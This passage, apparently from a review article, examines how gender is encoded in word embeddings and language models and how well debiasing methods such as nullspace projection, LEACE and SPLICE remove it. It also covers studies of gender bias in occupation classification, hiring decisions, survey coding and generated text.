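Random guessing would be right about half the time in the first two rows. They also repeated three association tests with first names. In both corrected sets, women's names were still closer to family and arts words, and men's names to career, maths and science words. The weakest of these results, for science in the Google News vectors, was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

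The clustering result is the most quoted but the least informative about occupations. The words that leaned most female included *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and those that leaned most male included *rookie* and *training camp*. A program could separate many of these words by distinguishing family and clothing from sport. A program can recover the gender labels from the vectors, which matters to anyone who wants to keep gender out of a decision, but the vectors may encode those labels only through subject matter.

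For professions in the Google News vectors, the original gender score accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the neighbour measure before the correction and 37 percent after it (the squares of 0.747 and 0.606). The correction weakened the relationship but fell far short of removing it. In gender-neutral GloVe, the share fell only from 67 to 63 percent.

The neighbour measure also has a weakness. It keeps the neighbours' old gender labels, so "chemist" counts as male if its neighbours are words like "physicist" and "engineer", even if all of these words have become neutral. In a later paper, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg concedes that such a score does not necessarily reflect any bias in the word itself.

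### Why two women's jobs stay close

Two invented vectors of length 1 show why removing the gender direction changes so little. *Receptionist* has a component of 0.4 on the gender direction and 0.6 on a direction for service contexts, such as customers and appointments. *Hairdresser* has 0.3 and 0.7. Their remaining components are at right angles to each other and add nothing to the similarity. The cosine is

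$$0.4\times0.3+0.6\times0.7=0.12+0.42=0.54$$

Neutralising removes the 0.12 that comes from gender. It also shortens the vectors to √0.84 and √0.91, and stretching them back to length 1 raises the rest slightly:

$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{0.84}\,\sqrt{0.91}}=0.48$$

The two titles are still close, although neither has any gender component left. Components of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large, so neutralising would change most pairs even less.

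Removing gender can reorder a word's neighbours even when the cosines change only slightly. Suppose *waiter* has no gender component and a service-context component of 0.7. Its cosine with *receptionist* rises from 0.42 to 0.46 when *receptionist* loses its gender component. *Hairdresser* is still closer to *receptionist* than *waiter* is, but its lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02.

Neutralising should therefore move men's service jobs up the list of neighbours, if they appear in the same contexts as women's. The modest fall in the neighbour correlation for professions fits this. Perhaps the fall was only modest because few men's jobs share those contexts, or perhaps gender also affects directions that the word pairs miss.

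### Removing every direction a linear classifier can use

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, pursued the second possibility. They let a program find the directions, in a method they named iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the gender label from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

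For a classifier that separates two groups with a unit vector **c**, the second step is

$$\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c})\,\mathbf{c}$$

Ravfogel and colleagues removed learned gender directions from GloVe vectors over 35 rounds, using 7,500 female-leaning, 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling female from male words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, but removing ten directions from pairs such as *she–he* lowered it only to 80.7 percent, so gender in these vectors is clearly not confined to the usual pairs.

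The method also passed most of the tests that the earlier methods had failed. The two clusters no longer matched gender at all, and the associations with first names were no longer significant. But a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

The cluster and neighbour results can differ without contradiction because they concern different scales. Sorting words into two clusters finds the largest division in the space. A small local group, such as hairdressers and manicurists among words for beauty treatments, can remain after that division has gone.

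Repeated removal may also be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the average female and the average male vector. This one projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of removal did, and it changed fewer nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds gave better results on the association test, but most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers had failed. The researchers therefore doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

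Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, examined a simpler way of removing more directions. They took the principal components of the differences between gender pairs and removed first one, then two, and so on. The first component accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in those differences, and the first ten for more than 93 percent. In GloVe, word2vec and fastText, removing the first component left neutral words with almost no gender component. This is nearly true by construction, because the first component is the gender direction. Removing more components made association scores rise and fall irregularly and moved the vectors steadily further from their original positions.

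### Erasing a label exactly

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can detect a label if and only if the groups it defines have the same average vector. A linear rule gives each word a score, and a group's average score is the score of its average vector. If female-typed and male-typed job titles have the same average vector, every linear rule therefore gives them the same average score. The rule then does no better than one that gives every word the same score, as measured by the loss functions that classifiers normally minimise.

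Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least:

$$r(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{Q}^{+}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{Q}\,(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

**Q** rescales the vectors so they vary equally in all directions, and **P** picks out the direction between the two group averages in the rescaled space. **Q**⁺ undoes the rescaling, and **x̄** is the average of all the vectors. With two groups, the formula removes one direction and needs no rounds of training.

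Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a BERT language model's vectors for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then no longer predict the person's gender better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

"Perfect linear concept erasure", the phrase in the paper's subtitle, guarantees less than it seems to. It makes the average scores of female-typed and male-typed titles equal, but a linear score can still help tell the groups apart. Suppose that after erasure, four female-typed titles score 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some direction, and four male-typed titles all score 0. Both averages are 0, as guaranteed, yet labeling scores above 0.5 as female and the rest as male gets seven of the eight titles right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise notes that when averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative for ranking one item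 above another.

Gender can also remain within groups of titles. Suppose high-status titles score 1 on some direction and low-status titles score 0, and female-typed titles of either kind score an extra 0.4. If 30 percent of female-typed titles and 70 percent of male-typed titles have high status, both averages are 0.7, so there is no difference to erase. Within each status group, though, female-typed titles still score 0.4 higher, which makes gender obvious. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this risk and, when working with biographies, trained each round's classifier on a single profession.

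Nonlinear classifiers may also detect gender after an edit meant to remove it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear method without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

The occupation study has only 204 job titles, each represented by a 300-dimensional vector. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate any two groups of titles, even randomly chosen ones. An eraser learned from these titles alone would therefore fit chance patterns in the list as well as gender. Learning the eraser from thousands of other words and then applying it to the titles would be safer.

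### Changing the training instead

Some methods are meant to keep the vectors from encoding gender in the first place. Adversarial training uses a second network to predict a word's gender score from its vector, and adjusts the vectors so that these predictions fail. Kenna (2021) applied Gonen and Goldberg's tests to this method in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*.

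| Vectors | Clusters match labels (%) | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 99.4 | 0.884 |
| Gender direction removed | 88.9 | 0.693 |
| Adversarial training | 66 | 0.431 |

These are good results, but the corpus was a single short book, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. The 400 words in the clustering test made up almost a third of that vocabulary. The method may not work as well on a web crawl.

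Another approach is to correct the training text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, further trained BERT and similar models on text balanced by swapping gendered words. They measured bias using the probabilities each model gave gendered words in sentences about professions. For *he* and *she*, BERT's bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08.

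Like the gender direction, that score measures the link between a profession and a pronoun, so it cannot show whether women's jobs still resemble one another. Swapping pronouns leaves the words about appointments and customers in place. In the invented co-occurrence counts from earlier, those words produced most of the similarity between *receptionist* and *hairdresser*.

### What a factor analysis would find afterwards

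Nobody seems to have repeated the factor analysis of occupations on corrected vectors. What follows is arithmetic about what such an analysis might find.

If ten job titles were all as similar to each other as *receptionist* and *hairdresser* are in the example, a single factor could reproduce their similarities with loadings of √0.54 = 0.73. After neutralising, the loadings would be √0.48 = 0.69, so the group would hardly change.

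But a fourth factor explains only what the first three leave unexplained. Suppose the first three predict a cosine of 0.40 for every pair in the group, both before and after the correction. The unexplained part then falls from 0.14 to 0.08, and the loadings on the fourth factor fall from 0.37 to 0.28. A gender factor could therefore weaken considerably, and perhaps drop below the fifth factor, even though the cosines barely change.

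The job titles that join the factor would be more informative than its size. *Waiter* and *barber* should score higher on it if the gender direction separated them from *waitress* and *hairdresser*. If their scores stay low, something else separates them, such as mentions of beards and salons or a part of gender that the usual word pairs don't capture.

Anyone running this test should also neutralise gender-marked titles such as *waitress*, *barmaid* and *stewardess*. The standard procedure deliberately leaves gender in these words, so they could still form a factor for that reason alone.

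The published tests suggest that a gender factor of some kind would survive the removal. Gonen and Goldberg list *receptionist* and *hairdresser* among the words that still group with others of the same implicit gender, and the neighbour correlations for professions stayed high after 35 rounds of removal. This evidence is indirect because a word's neighbours can be any words, while the factor analysis compares only job titles.

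### What happens to prestige

Removing gender also changes prestige scores if the two axes overlap. Let **p** be a prestige axis of length 1. Before the vector returns to length 1, a title's new prestige score is

$$\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

Removing gender leaves prestige scores unchanged if the gender and prestige axes are at right angles. The rough calculation for American texts in the previous section gave a cosine of −0.175 between them. At that value, a female-typed title with a gender component of 0.4 gains 0.07 in prestige, and a male-typed title with a component of −0.3 loses about 0.05. The gap narrows by 0.12 for any two jobs with these gender components.

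The effect of removing gender on the prestige scores depends on why gender and prestige overlap. The correction removes an error from the scores of women's jobs if the overlap reflects how people write about women in general, but it removes accurate information about the texts if writers hold these particular jobs in lower regard. Comparing the scores with prestige ratings before and after the correction would help show whether it improves them.

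Exact erasure goes further by giving female-typed and male-typed titles the same average vector, and therefore the same average score on every linear axis, including prestige, education and wealth. Most of the women's jobs on the 2021 study's list are low- or middle-status service jobs, so erasing gender this way would also erase a status difference that has little to do with pronouns.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, devised a method for this kind of conflict, which they call SPLICE. It removes the same directions as LEACE but adds a second condition. If Σ<sub>xz</sub> holds the covariances between the vectors and the label to be erased, and Σ<sub>xy</sub> those between the vectors and a quantity worth keeping, the projection **P** must satisfy

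$$\mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xz}=\mathbf{0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}$$

With gender as the label and ISEI as the quantity to keep, each entry of the vectors would covary with ISEI exactly as before.

Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone trains a new linear model on the corrected vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because what the model can still learn depends only on which directions were removed. SPLICE should therefore help most when a researcher instead keeps using a prestige axis built beforehand. Even then, female-typed and male-typed titles would have the same average score on that axis, so the scores could not reproduce a real difference in average status. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on professions, pronouns and images, and nobody seems to have tried it on occupational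 prestige.

### Removing grammatical gender but sparing job titles

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, including the words for tables and books. Removing no gender from the vectors leaves grammar mixed with stereotypes, but removing all of it would blur the difference between the Spanish words *actor* and *actriz*, which name a man and a woman.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* describes a way to separate grammatical gender from associations with men or women. It uses about 6,000 nouns per language for inanimate things, whose grammatical gender is unrelated to sex. A language model produces a vector for each noun in short, neutral sentences. The grammatical direction is the difference between the average masculine vector and the average feminine vector, and the method removes each word's component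 along it.

The experiments used four language models and 100 pairs of masculine and feminine job titles per language. Averaged over all settings, removing the direction eliminated 93 percent of the gender gap among inanimate nouns and kept 82 percent of the gap between paired job titles. Two other, more complex ways of finding the direction did worse overall. The best result came from a Spanish model, with 98 percent removed and 92 percent kept.

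The article describes the measurement in two ways, and one can't be right because the gap along the removed direction would always be zero. The figures presumably come from a separate axis for male and female meaning. It is also hard to interpret a result where most of the gap remains, because the gap between *profesor* and *profesora*, for example, may reflect stereotypes as well as the fact that *profesora* names a woman.

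The method would still be useful before a factor analysis of titles in a language such as Slovene, where grammar alone could group all the feminine forms. If women's service jobs still formed a factor after grammatical gender was removed, grammar would be a less likely explanation. However, the researchers tested the method only on Spanish and French, which lack Slovene's neuter gender.

### Whether to correct at all

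Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that software using word vectors can worsen gender bias in society. They are responding to the objection that the vectors merely reflect society, so society is what should be corrected. Suppose a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students, identical except for the names John and Mary. If the vectors place computing terms closer to men's names, John's page comes first, and Mary becomes harder to find. They accept that gender associations might be useful statistics in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

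Word vectors are a much better record of how people write than of who does which job, and the objection conflates the two. They are a mediocre record of employment because their scores follow official figures only loosely in some studies, and they can keep a male image of a profession for decades after women have entered it. But a historian or sociologist studying how people write would delete the evidence by correcting the vectors first. Zhao and colleagues give a related reason for storing gender separately, which is that medicine and social science sometimes need it.

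Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, argue that what counts as bias depends on the person and the purpose. They let the user choose how much to remove:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}-\theta\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}$$

θ sets how much of the gender component is removed from a word's vector, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. In Japanese Wikipedia vectors, full removal cut the accuracy of sorting words into five topics from 0.949 to 0.855. Accuracy was 0.933 with θ between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the topic.

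That loss is surprisingly large. Their program finds the original word nearest to each corrected vector and then sorts that word by topic. Even a word with a gender component of 0.3 has a cosine of 0.95 with its corrected vector, so the nearest original word should nearly always be the word itself. Part of the loss may come from the search procedure. Bolukbasi and colleagues found almost no loss on their own benchmarks, but those tested something different.

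Gonen and Goldberg object that correcting the vectors can give false assurance. A program that screens CVs may never use *she* or *he*, but it can learn to favour words found in men's CVs, and the corrected vectors still group such words together. An auditor who checks only the gender direction would find nothing wrong. Comparing the program's decisions about women and men directly is a safer check.

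## Gender and occupation in language models, and unequal treatment

Researchers can easily compare how a language model treats women and men by giving it the same CV twice, first with a woman's name and then with a man's, and checking whether the answer changes. They can also examine the vectors that the model computed along the way. Gender in these vectors predicts only some of the unequal treatment, and the treatment varies with the model, the task and the language.

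### Early studies of biographies and software

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues collected online biographies of people in 28 occupations and tested how well programs could identify each person's occupation. They compared true positive rates for women and men, which are the percentages of each group in an occupation that the program classifies correctly. If a program recognises 90 percent of female nurses but only 80 percent of male nurses, a recruiter who uses it to search for nurses will miss men twice as often as women. According to *Mind the Gap*, by Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, names and pronouns skewed the predictions in occupations dominated by one sex. Some bias towards the majority sex remained after explicit gender words were removed, because other words in the biographies also hinted at gender.

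*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, the study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mentioned earlier, found no link between bias scores for word vectors and unfair behaviour in software. "Intrinsic" bias is measured in the model itself, and "application" or "extrinsic" bias is measured in a task it performs. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the later evidence as mixed. It also notes that the early studies mostly used static vectors and tasks such as detecting abusive language, which differ greatly from the decisions people now give to language models.

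### Measuring the same bias twice

Studies may have conflicting results partly because researchers measured intrinsic and extrinsic bias in different ways. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, therefore used one measure for both. Each of their sentences contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in this invented example: "The receptionist phoned the mechanic because she was late." The model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when the pronoun was female.

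The first method compared the probabilities that the model gave the two occupations as a continuation of the text. The second used a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. In all four open models tested, the two methods' bias scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations.

This is good evidence that prompting doesn't remove a model's stereotypes, but it doesn't contradict the older finding about vectors. Both measurements record the model's choices on the same sentences, and neither uses the positions of words in a vector space. A high correlation also says nothing about the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model tested, average bias fell from 22 to 10 percent when the researchers asked the question directly, although the occupations kept much the same order. (The printed multiple-choice results without examples are identical for two of the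 smaller models, presumably because of a copying error.)

Most of the remaining bias was in sentences like the example, where grammar allows either answer. In sentences with only one possible answer, Llama 3 70B's bias was under 3 percent. Stereotypes are least harmful when the text makes the answer clear, but real requests are often ambiguous.

### A gender direction inside language models

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, compared the vectors of four open models with the models' behaviour. The models have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model.

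They built a gender direction from nine of the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used for static vectors. They left out *Mary–John* because they planned to test the direction on first names. They averaged each gender word's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. The first principal component explained 32 to 42 percent of the variation in the differences between paired words' vectors, depending on the model. This is less than the 48 percent Kresin and colleagues found for static vectors with other word pairs.

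To check the gender direction, An and colleagues tried to predict whether each of 470 first names belonged mostly to women or men. One classifier used the name's whole vector, and another used only its projection onto that direction.

| Model | Accuracy with whole vector (%) | Accuracy with gender direction only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 |
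| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 |

Using one number per name was about as accurate as using the thousands of numbers in the whole vector. It was more accurate in two models, probably because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names picks up chance patterns. Using a random direction gave 47 to 56 percent accuracy. The list deliberately included names that both sexes use, which limits the accuracy of any method.

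An occupation could also change the gender in a name's vector. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Hunter is a nurse. Is Hunter male or female? Answer: Hunter is" and compared the name's vectors before and after the occupation. These models process text from left to right, so the first vector cannot contain information about the job. The name's vector moved further towards the female side after a stereotypically female occupation than after a stereotypically male one, and the model gave "female" a higher probability as the next word. The effect was largest for ambiguous names. In every model except OLMo-7B, strongly male or female names mostly kept their gender whatever the job.

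These models still associate occupations with gender, and the association also affects how they represent other words in the sentence. In static embeddings, by contrast, even if the vector for *nurse* leans female, it cannot change the vector for *Hunter*.

### From name vectors to predictions

An and colleagues then used the *Bias in Bios* biographies to test whether gender in a name's vector predicts unequal treatment. For each of the 28 occupations, they took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies, with names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked each of the four models for the person's occupation, using over 12 million prompts in total. Every name appeared with the same biographies, so any difference between names in the predicted occupations must come from the names themselves.

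Llama-3.1-8B tended to recognise dietitians more accurately, and pastors less accurately, when a higher percentage of a name's bearers were women (correlations of 0.68 and −0.55). In one biography, a nutrition coach writes about her pregnancy and becoming a mother. The model answered "dietitian" when she was named Bonnie or Laquinta, but "personal trainer" when she was named Hunter or Duc. This is one example among millions, but it shows that a name can outweigh better evidence of gender in the text.

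For each occupation, the researchers also measured how closely the gender in a name's vector tracked the probability that the model gave the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between this measure and the bias in the model's answers was 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The measure therefore accounts for about 37 and 58 percent, respectively, of the variation in how the occupations rank by bias.

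The internal measure is useful, but it could be badly wrong about individual occupations. It missed bias in the answers for *nurse* and *journalist*, and suggested bias for *physician* and *accountant* where the answers showed little. An auditor could use it to choose which occupations to test first, but would still have to test the answers.

An and colleagues scored the name, whereas earlier work on static vectors usually scored how female the occupation word is. Their results don't show whether the position of *dietitian* on the gender direction would have predicted the same bias.

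### When a sentence states the person's gender

Contextual vectors should be able to correct a stereotype. In "The woman is a plumber", the vector for *plumber* could move towards the female side because the plumber is a woman. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this in a Dutch BERT model they had trained from scratch on 508 books.

They trained a classifier to separate the vectors of female and male words, such as the Dutch words for *queen* and *king*, and used the direction that separated them best. By the end of training, the classifier was right more than 92 percent of the time. They then put occupation titles into 5,148 short sentences and checked whether the title's vector fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. It did in 82.5 percent of sentences that fitted the stereotype for the job and 43.7 percent of those that went against it.

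The form of the title mattered more than the subject. Dutch has some female titles, such as *directrice* (director), but speakers also use the unmarked form *directeur* for women. When a woman had a stereotypically male job, the vector fell on the female side 83 percent of the time with a female title and 9 percent with an unmarked one.

The published accuracies can be rearranged to show how often an unmarked title fell on the female side with each kind of subject.

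| Stereotype for the job | Subject is a man (%) | Subject is a woman (%) |
|---|---|---|
| male | 7 | 9 |
| female | 60 | 60 |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. This count could miss small movements, because it includes only vectors that cross from one side to the other. The score as printed also omits the classifier's constant term, so zero may not be the true boundary between female and male. The titles of female-typed jobs are the better test, because they fall on both sides of zero and some are presumably close to it.

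Despite these results, the model could still encode the person's gender in the vector for *woman* or in some other direction of the vector for *plumber*. The model is also very small by current standards, with about 26 million words of training text, and Klein and colleagues did not test it on any practical task. Larger models may use cues such as *woman* much better. But a vector does not necessarily reflect a person's stated gender just because it is contextual.

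### Many meanings in a few dimensions

Changing gender in a language model can change other judgments, because directions for different meanings overlap. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied this overlap in the first layer of several language models. That layer gives each token (a word or piece of a word) one fixed vector, much like a static embedding, before later layers adjust it to the context.

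One study built 28 scales from opposites such as *kind–cruel* and *foolish–wise*, and placed 301 everyday words on each. The words' positions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from an American survey. In the Gemma 3 models, three principal components captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11 percent if the scales were unrelated. The first component was clearly evaluation, from bad to good. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, the dimension that matters most for prestige, and the third roughly matched activity.

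Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found similar structure in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. They used 360 words and 32 scales. In Llama, the first three components explained more than 70 percent of the variation in the words' scores.

Both studies also changed the vectors and observed the effect on the models' answers, a technique called steering. In the 2026 study, the researchers moved a word's vector **w** along one scale by a third of its length:

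$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}+0.33\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\hat{\mathbf{f}}$$

Here **f̂** is the scale's direction, with length 1. If another scale's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with **f̂**, the word's score on that scale rises by 0.33 × 0.3, or about a tenth of the word's length. Moving *winter* towards *beautiful*, for example, should also make a model more likely to call winter kind. These side effects on the models' answers were larger for scales with larger cosines. They were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one, but steering had less effect of any kind on the larger model, so its scales may overlap just as much.

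Removing gender from a language model could therefore change how powerful or competent an occupation seems, as it could with static vectors. Neither study measured this for occupations.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested rescaling the vector space, a common way to reduce the overlap between directions. Rescaling lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 20 percent. Part of the overlap evidently reflects how people use the words, so removing it also removes accurate information about meaning.

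### Has anyone repeated the occupation factor analysis?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 factor analysis with vectors from language models. The two studies of meaning scales use the most similar method, but they start from scales the researchers chose, not from similarities between words, and they use general words such as *army* and *city*.

The analysis in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding* would be awkward to repeat in the first layer of a language model. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of their 360 words because the models split them into several tokens. The loss would probably be far greater with this paper's word list, which includes titles such as *agrologist*, *anaesthesiologist* and *blocklayer*.

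Kozlowski and Boutyline's method avoids this problem. They gave the model four short prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the vectors across all tokens and prompts. A researcher could do the same for the occupation titles, subtract the average vector from each title's vector, calculate the cosines and run the original analysis. The subtraction would be important because the prompts' shared wording would affect every title's vector. The result may also depend on the layer, since Kozlowski and Boutyline found the clearest structure at different depths in small and large models.

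### An internal score for expertise

Gender could also affect how a model represents a person's competence, even when its answers look fair. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this effect in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They subtracted the average vector for statements by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the average vector for statements by experts. Projecting a prompt's vector onto the difference gives an expertise score.

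They then tested whether the direction affects decisions. They gave the models 111 CVs for an information technology job, each with four versions of the name (Black or White, female or male), and asked for a yes or no on hiring the person. The table shows the percentage of yes answers before and after steering.

| Model | No steering | Towards expert | Towards novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6 | 74.6 | 24.8 |
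| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 | 98.9 | 41.2 |

The direction clearly affects hiring, though steering Gemma-2-9B towards *expert* changed nothing. It is less clear that the direction represents expertise in particular. In Llama-3-8B, accepted candidates had slightly lower expertise scores than rejected ones. The direction also had high cosine similarity with the directions for most of the other work-related qualities tested, and steering Llama-3-8B towards adaptability or collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100 percent. Overlap between meaning scales would produce this kind of result.

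Fuentes and Mueller conclude that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the expertise score even where the outputs show no difference, but their statements about gender are inconsistent.

| Comparison of women and men | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Expertise score after career questions, averaged over occupations | The main text describes the score as responsive to gender, but a figure caption reports no significant difference |
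| Expertise score within single occupations | Differences vary by occupation and model; the text calls some differences between groups significant without specifying any between women and men |
| Reading level of the model's answer | No significant difference |
| Hiring rate | No significant difference |
| Expertise score in the hiring task | The main text describes differences between groups, but an appendix reports no significant ones |

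The paper therefore identifies no specific difference between women and men as statistically significant, and it gives no test results for gender. Socioeconomic status had a clearer effect, but it also appeared in the reading level of the answers. The evidence is weakest for the most interesting claim, that the models have an internal gender bias that does not appear in their outputs.

The hiring rates themselves were very close. Each model judged 222 CVs with women's names and 222 with men's.

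| Model | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 106 | 109 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 172 | 176 |
| Llama-3-8B | 212 | 211 |

A small bias could still exist, because the published margins of error for Gemma-2-2B are about 9 percentage points either way for each group of 111 CVs. The women's and men's CVs differed only in the name, so counting how often changing the name changed the decision would be a more sensitive test.

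In Gemma-2-2B, men's CVs had internal expertise scores about 0.13 higher than women's. That is more than half the 0.23 gap between accepted and rejected candidates, though both gaps are small relative to the scores, which were about 35. The appendix reports no significant difference between groups, so the gap between men and women may be due to chance. In Gemma-2-9B, the clearest gaps after career questions went against the usual stereotype, with higher scores for Black and Hispanic women and lower scores for White men.

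### Hiring by newer models

In the largest of these hiring tests, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) studied ten open models from ten companies and institutes, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two realistic candidate profiles, and the model chose one candidate to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to produce eight combinations of gender, race (Black or White) and age. They repeated every comparison 20 times and put the changed profile first in half of the runs, because the order of options can affect a model's choice. This came to 121,600 decisions per model.

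Age was the main source of inequality. Post-training shifted callback rates against older candidates by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the shift went in this direction in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues also review earlier hiring tests, which mostly looked at race and gender. Some found discrimination against women and others found the reverse, so a single test cannot establish how language models in general treat women in hiring.

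Bone and colleagues also measured how often all the models rejected the same candidate. Post-training raised this rate from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, largely because the models' judgments of which skills and degrees fitted a job became more similar. The rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the eight demographic groups. If ten employers each independently reject half of all applicants, only about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten, compared with half if the employers make identical decisions. A modest bias that many models share can therefore do more harm than a larger one that differs between employers.

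The test covers 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. This leaves out receptionists, waitresses, babysitters and hairdressers, so the test provides little evidence about the jobs in the gender factor. All ten models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Coding women's and men's job titles

Unequal treatment can also enter official statistics. Survey researchers have to turn answers such as "teacher" into standard occupation codes, and the German system has 1,286 of them. Embedding models can suggest codes by finding the official descriptions whose vectors are closest to the answer's vector.

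Kononykhina and colleagues tested five such models on 39 German titles, each in a masculine and a feminine form. The two forms led to different lists of five suggested codes for 54 to 82 percent of the pairs, depending on the model and the official text it searched. One model's suggestions included *composer* and *publishing manager* for *Autor* (male author), but *editor* and *notary* for *Autorin* (female author).

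These percentages exaggerate the practical problem, because a list counts as different if even one of its five codes changes. Whether the list includes the correct code matters more. OpenAI's model included it more often for feminine titles in five of seven set-ups, by as much as 72 to 54 percent. IBM's model had similar results for both forms in most set-ups, but in one it included the correct code more often for masculine titles, by 64 to 49 percent. With 39 titles of each form, those gaps amount to only seven and six titles. The models' output depends on which form is used, but not in a way that consistently disadvantages women.

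The program picks the nearest descriptions, so the geometry of the vectors leads directly to the outcome. No later step can correct a gender difference in the title's vector. The link between vectors and unequal treatment should be stronger here than in a chatbot, which can use the rest of the conversation.

### Occupations in generated text

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, examined what models write about people in 18 occupations, including receptionist, nurse, surgeon and lawyer. They collected 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models, among them GPT-4o, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model chose a gendered word from a list to complete a sentence, and wrote stories and news articles.

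The stereotype score is the share of outputs with the stereotypical gender minus the share with the opposite one. A score of 0.6 could mean that 80 percent of nurses were women and 20 percent were men. In English, the scores were about 0.5 to 0.8 when the model had to choose a word, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories, and close to zero in news articles. In Chinese, all three tasks gave scores between about 0.2 and 0.7. A forced choice evidently exaggerates how stereotyped a model's ordinary English writing is.

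A model can have a stereotype score near zero and still write about one gender much more than the other. The English news articles featured far more women than men, while the French stories featured mostly men. Suppose a model writes about a woman in 80 percent of its articles, whatever the occupation. The eight occupations that the researchers classed as female then score 0.6 and the ten male ones score −0.6, so the average is about −0.07 even though the model favours women in every occupation.

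Gender also affected words other than names and pronouns. Feng and colleagues deleted the main character's name and a list of gendered words, then trained a classifier to guess whether the character was female or male. Given one text about a woman and one about a man, the classifier ranked the text about the woman as more female 63 percent of the time for English stories and 77 percent for English news, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In French the figure stayed above 95 percent, because adjectives and other words still agree with the character's gender.

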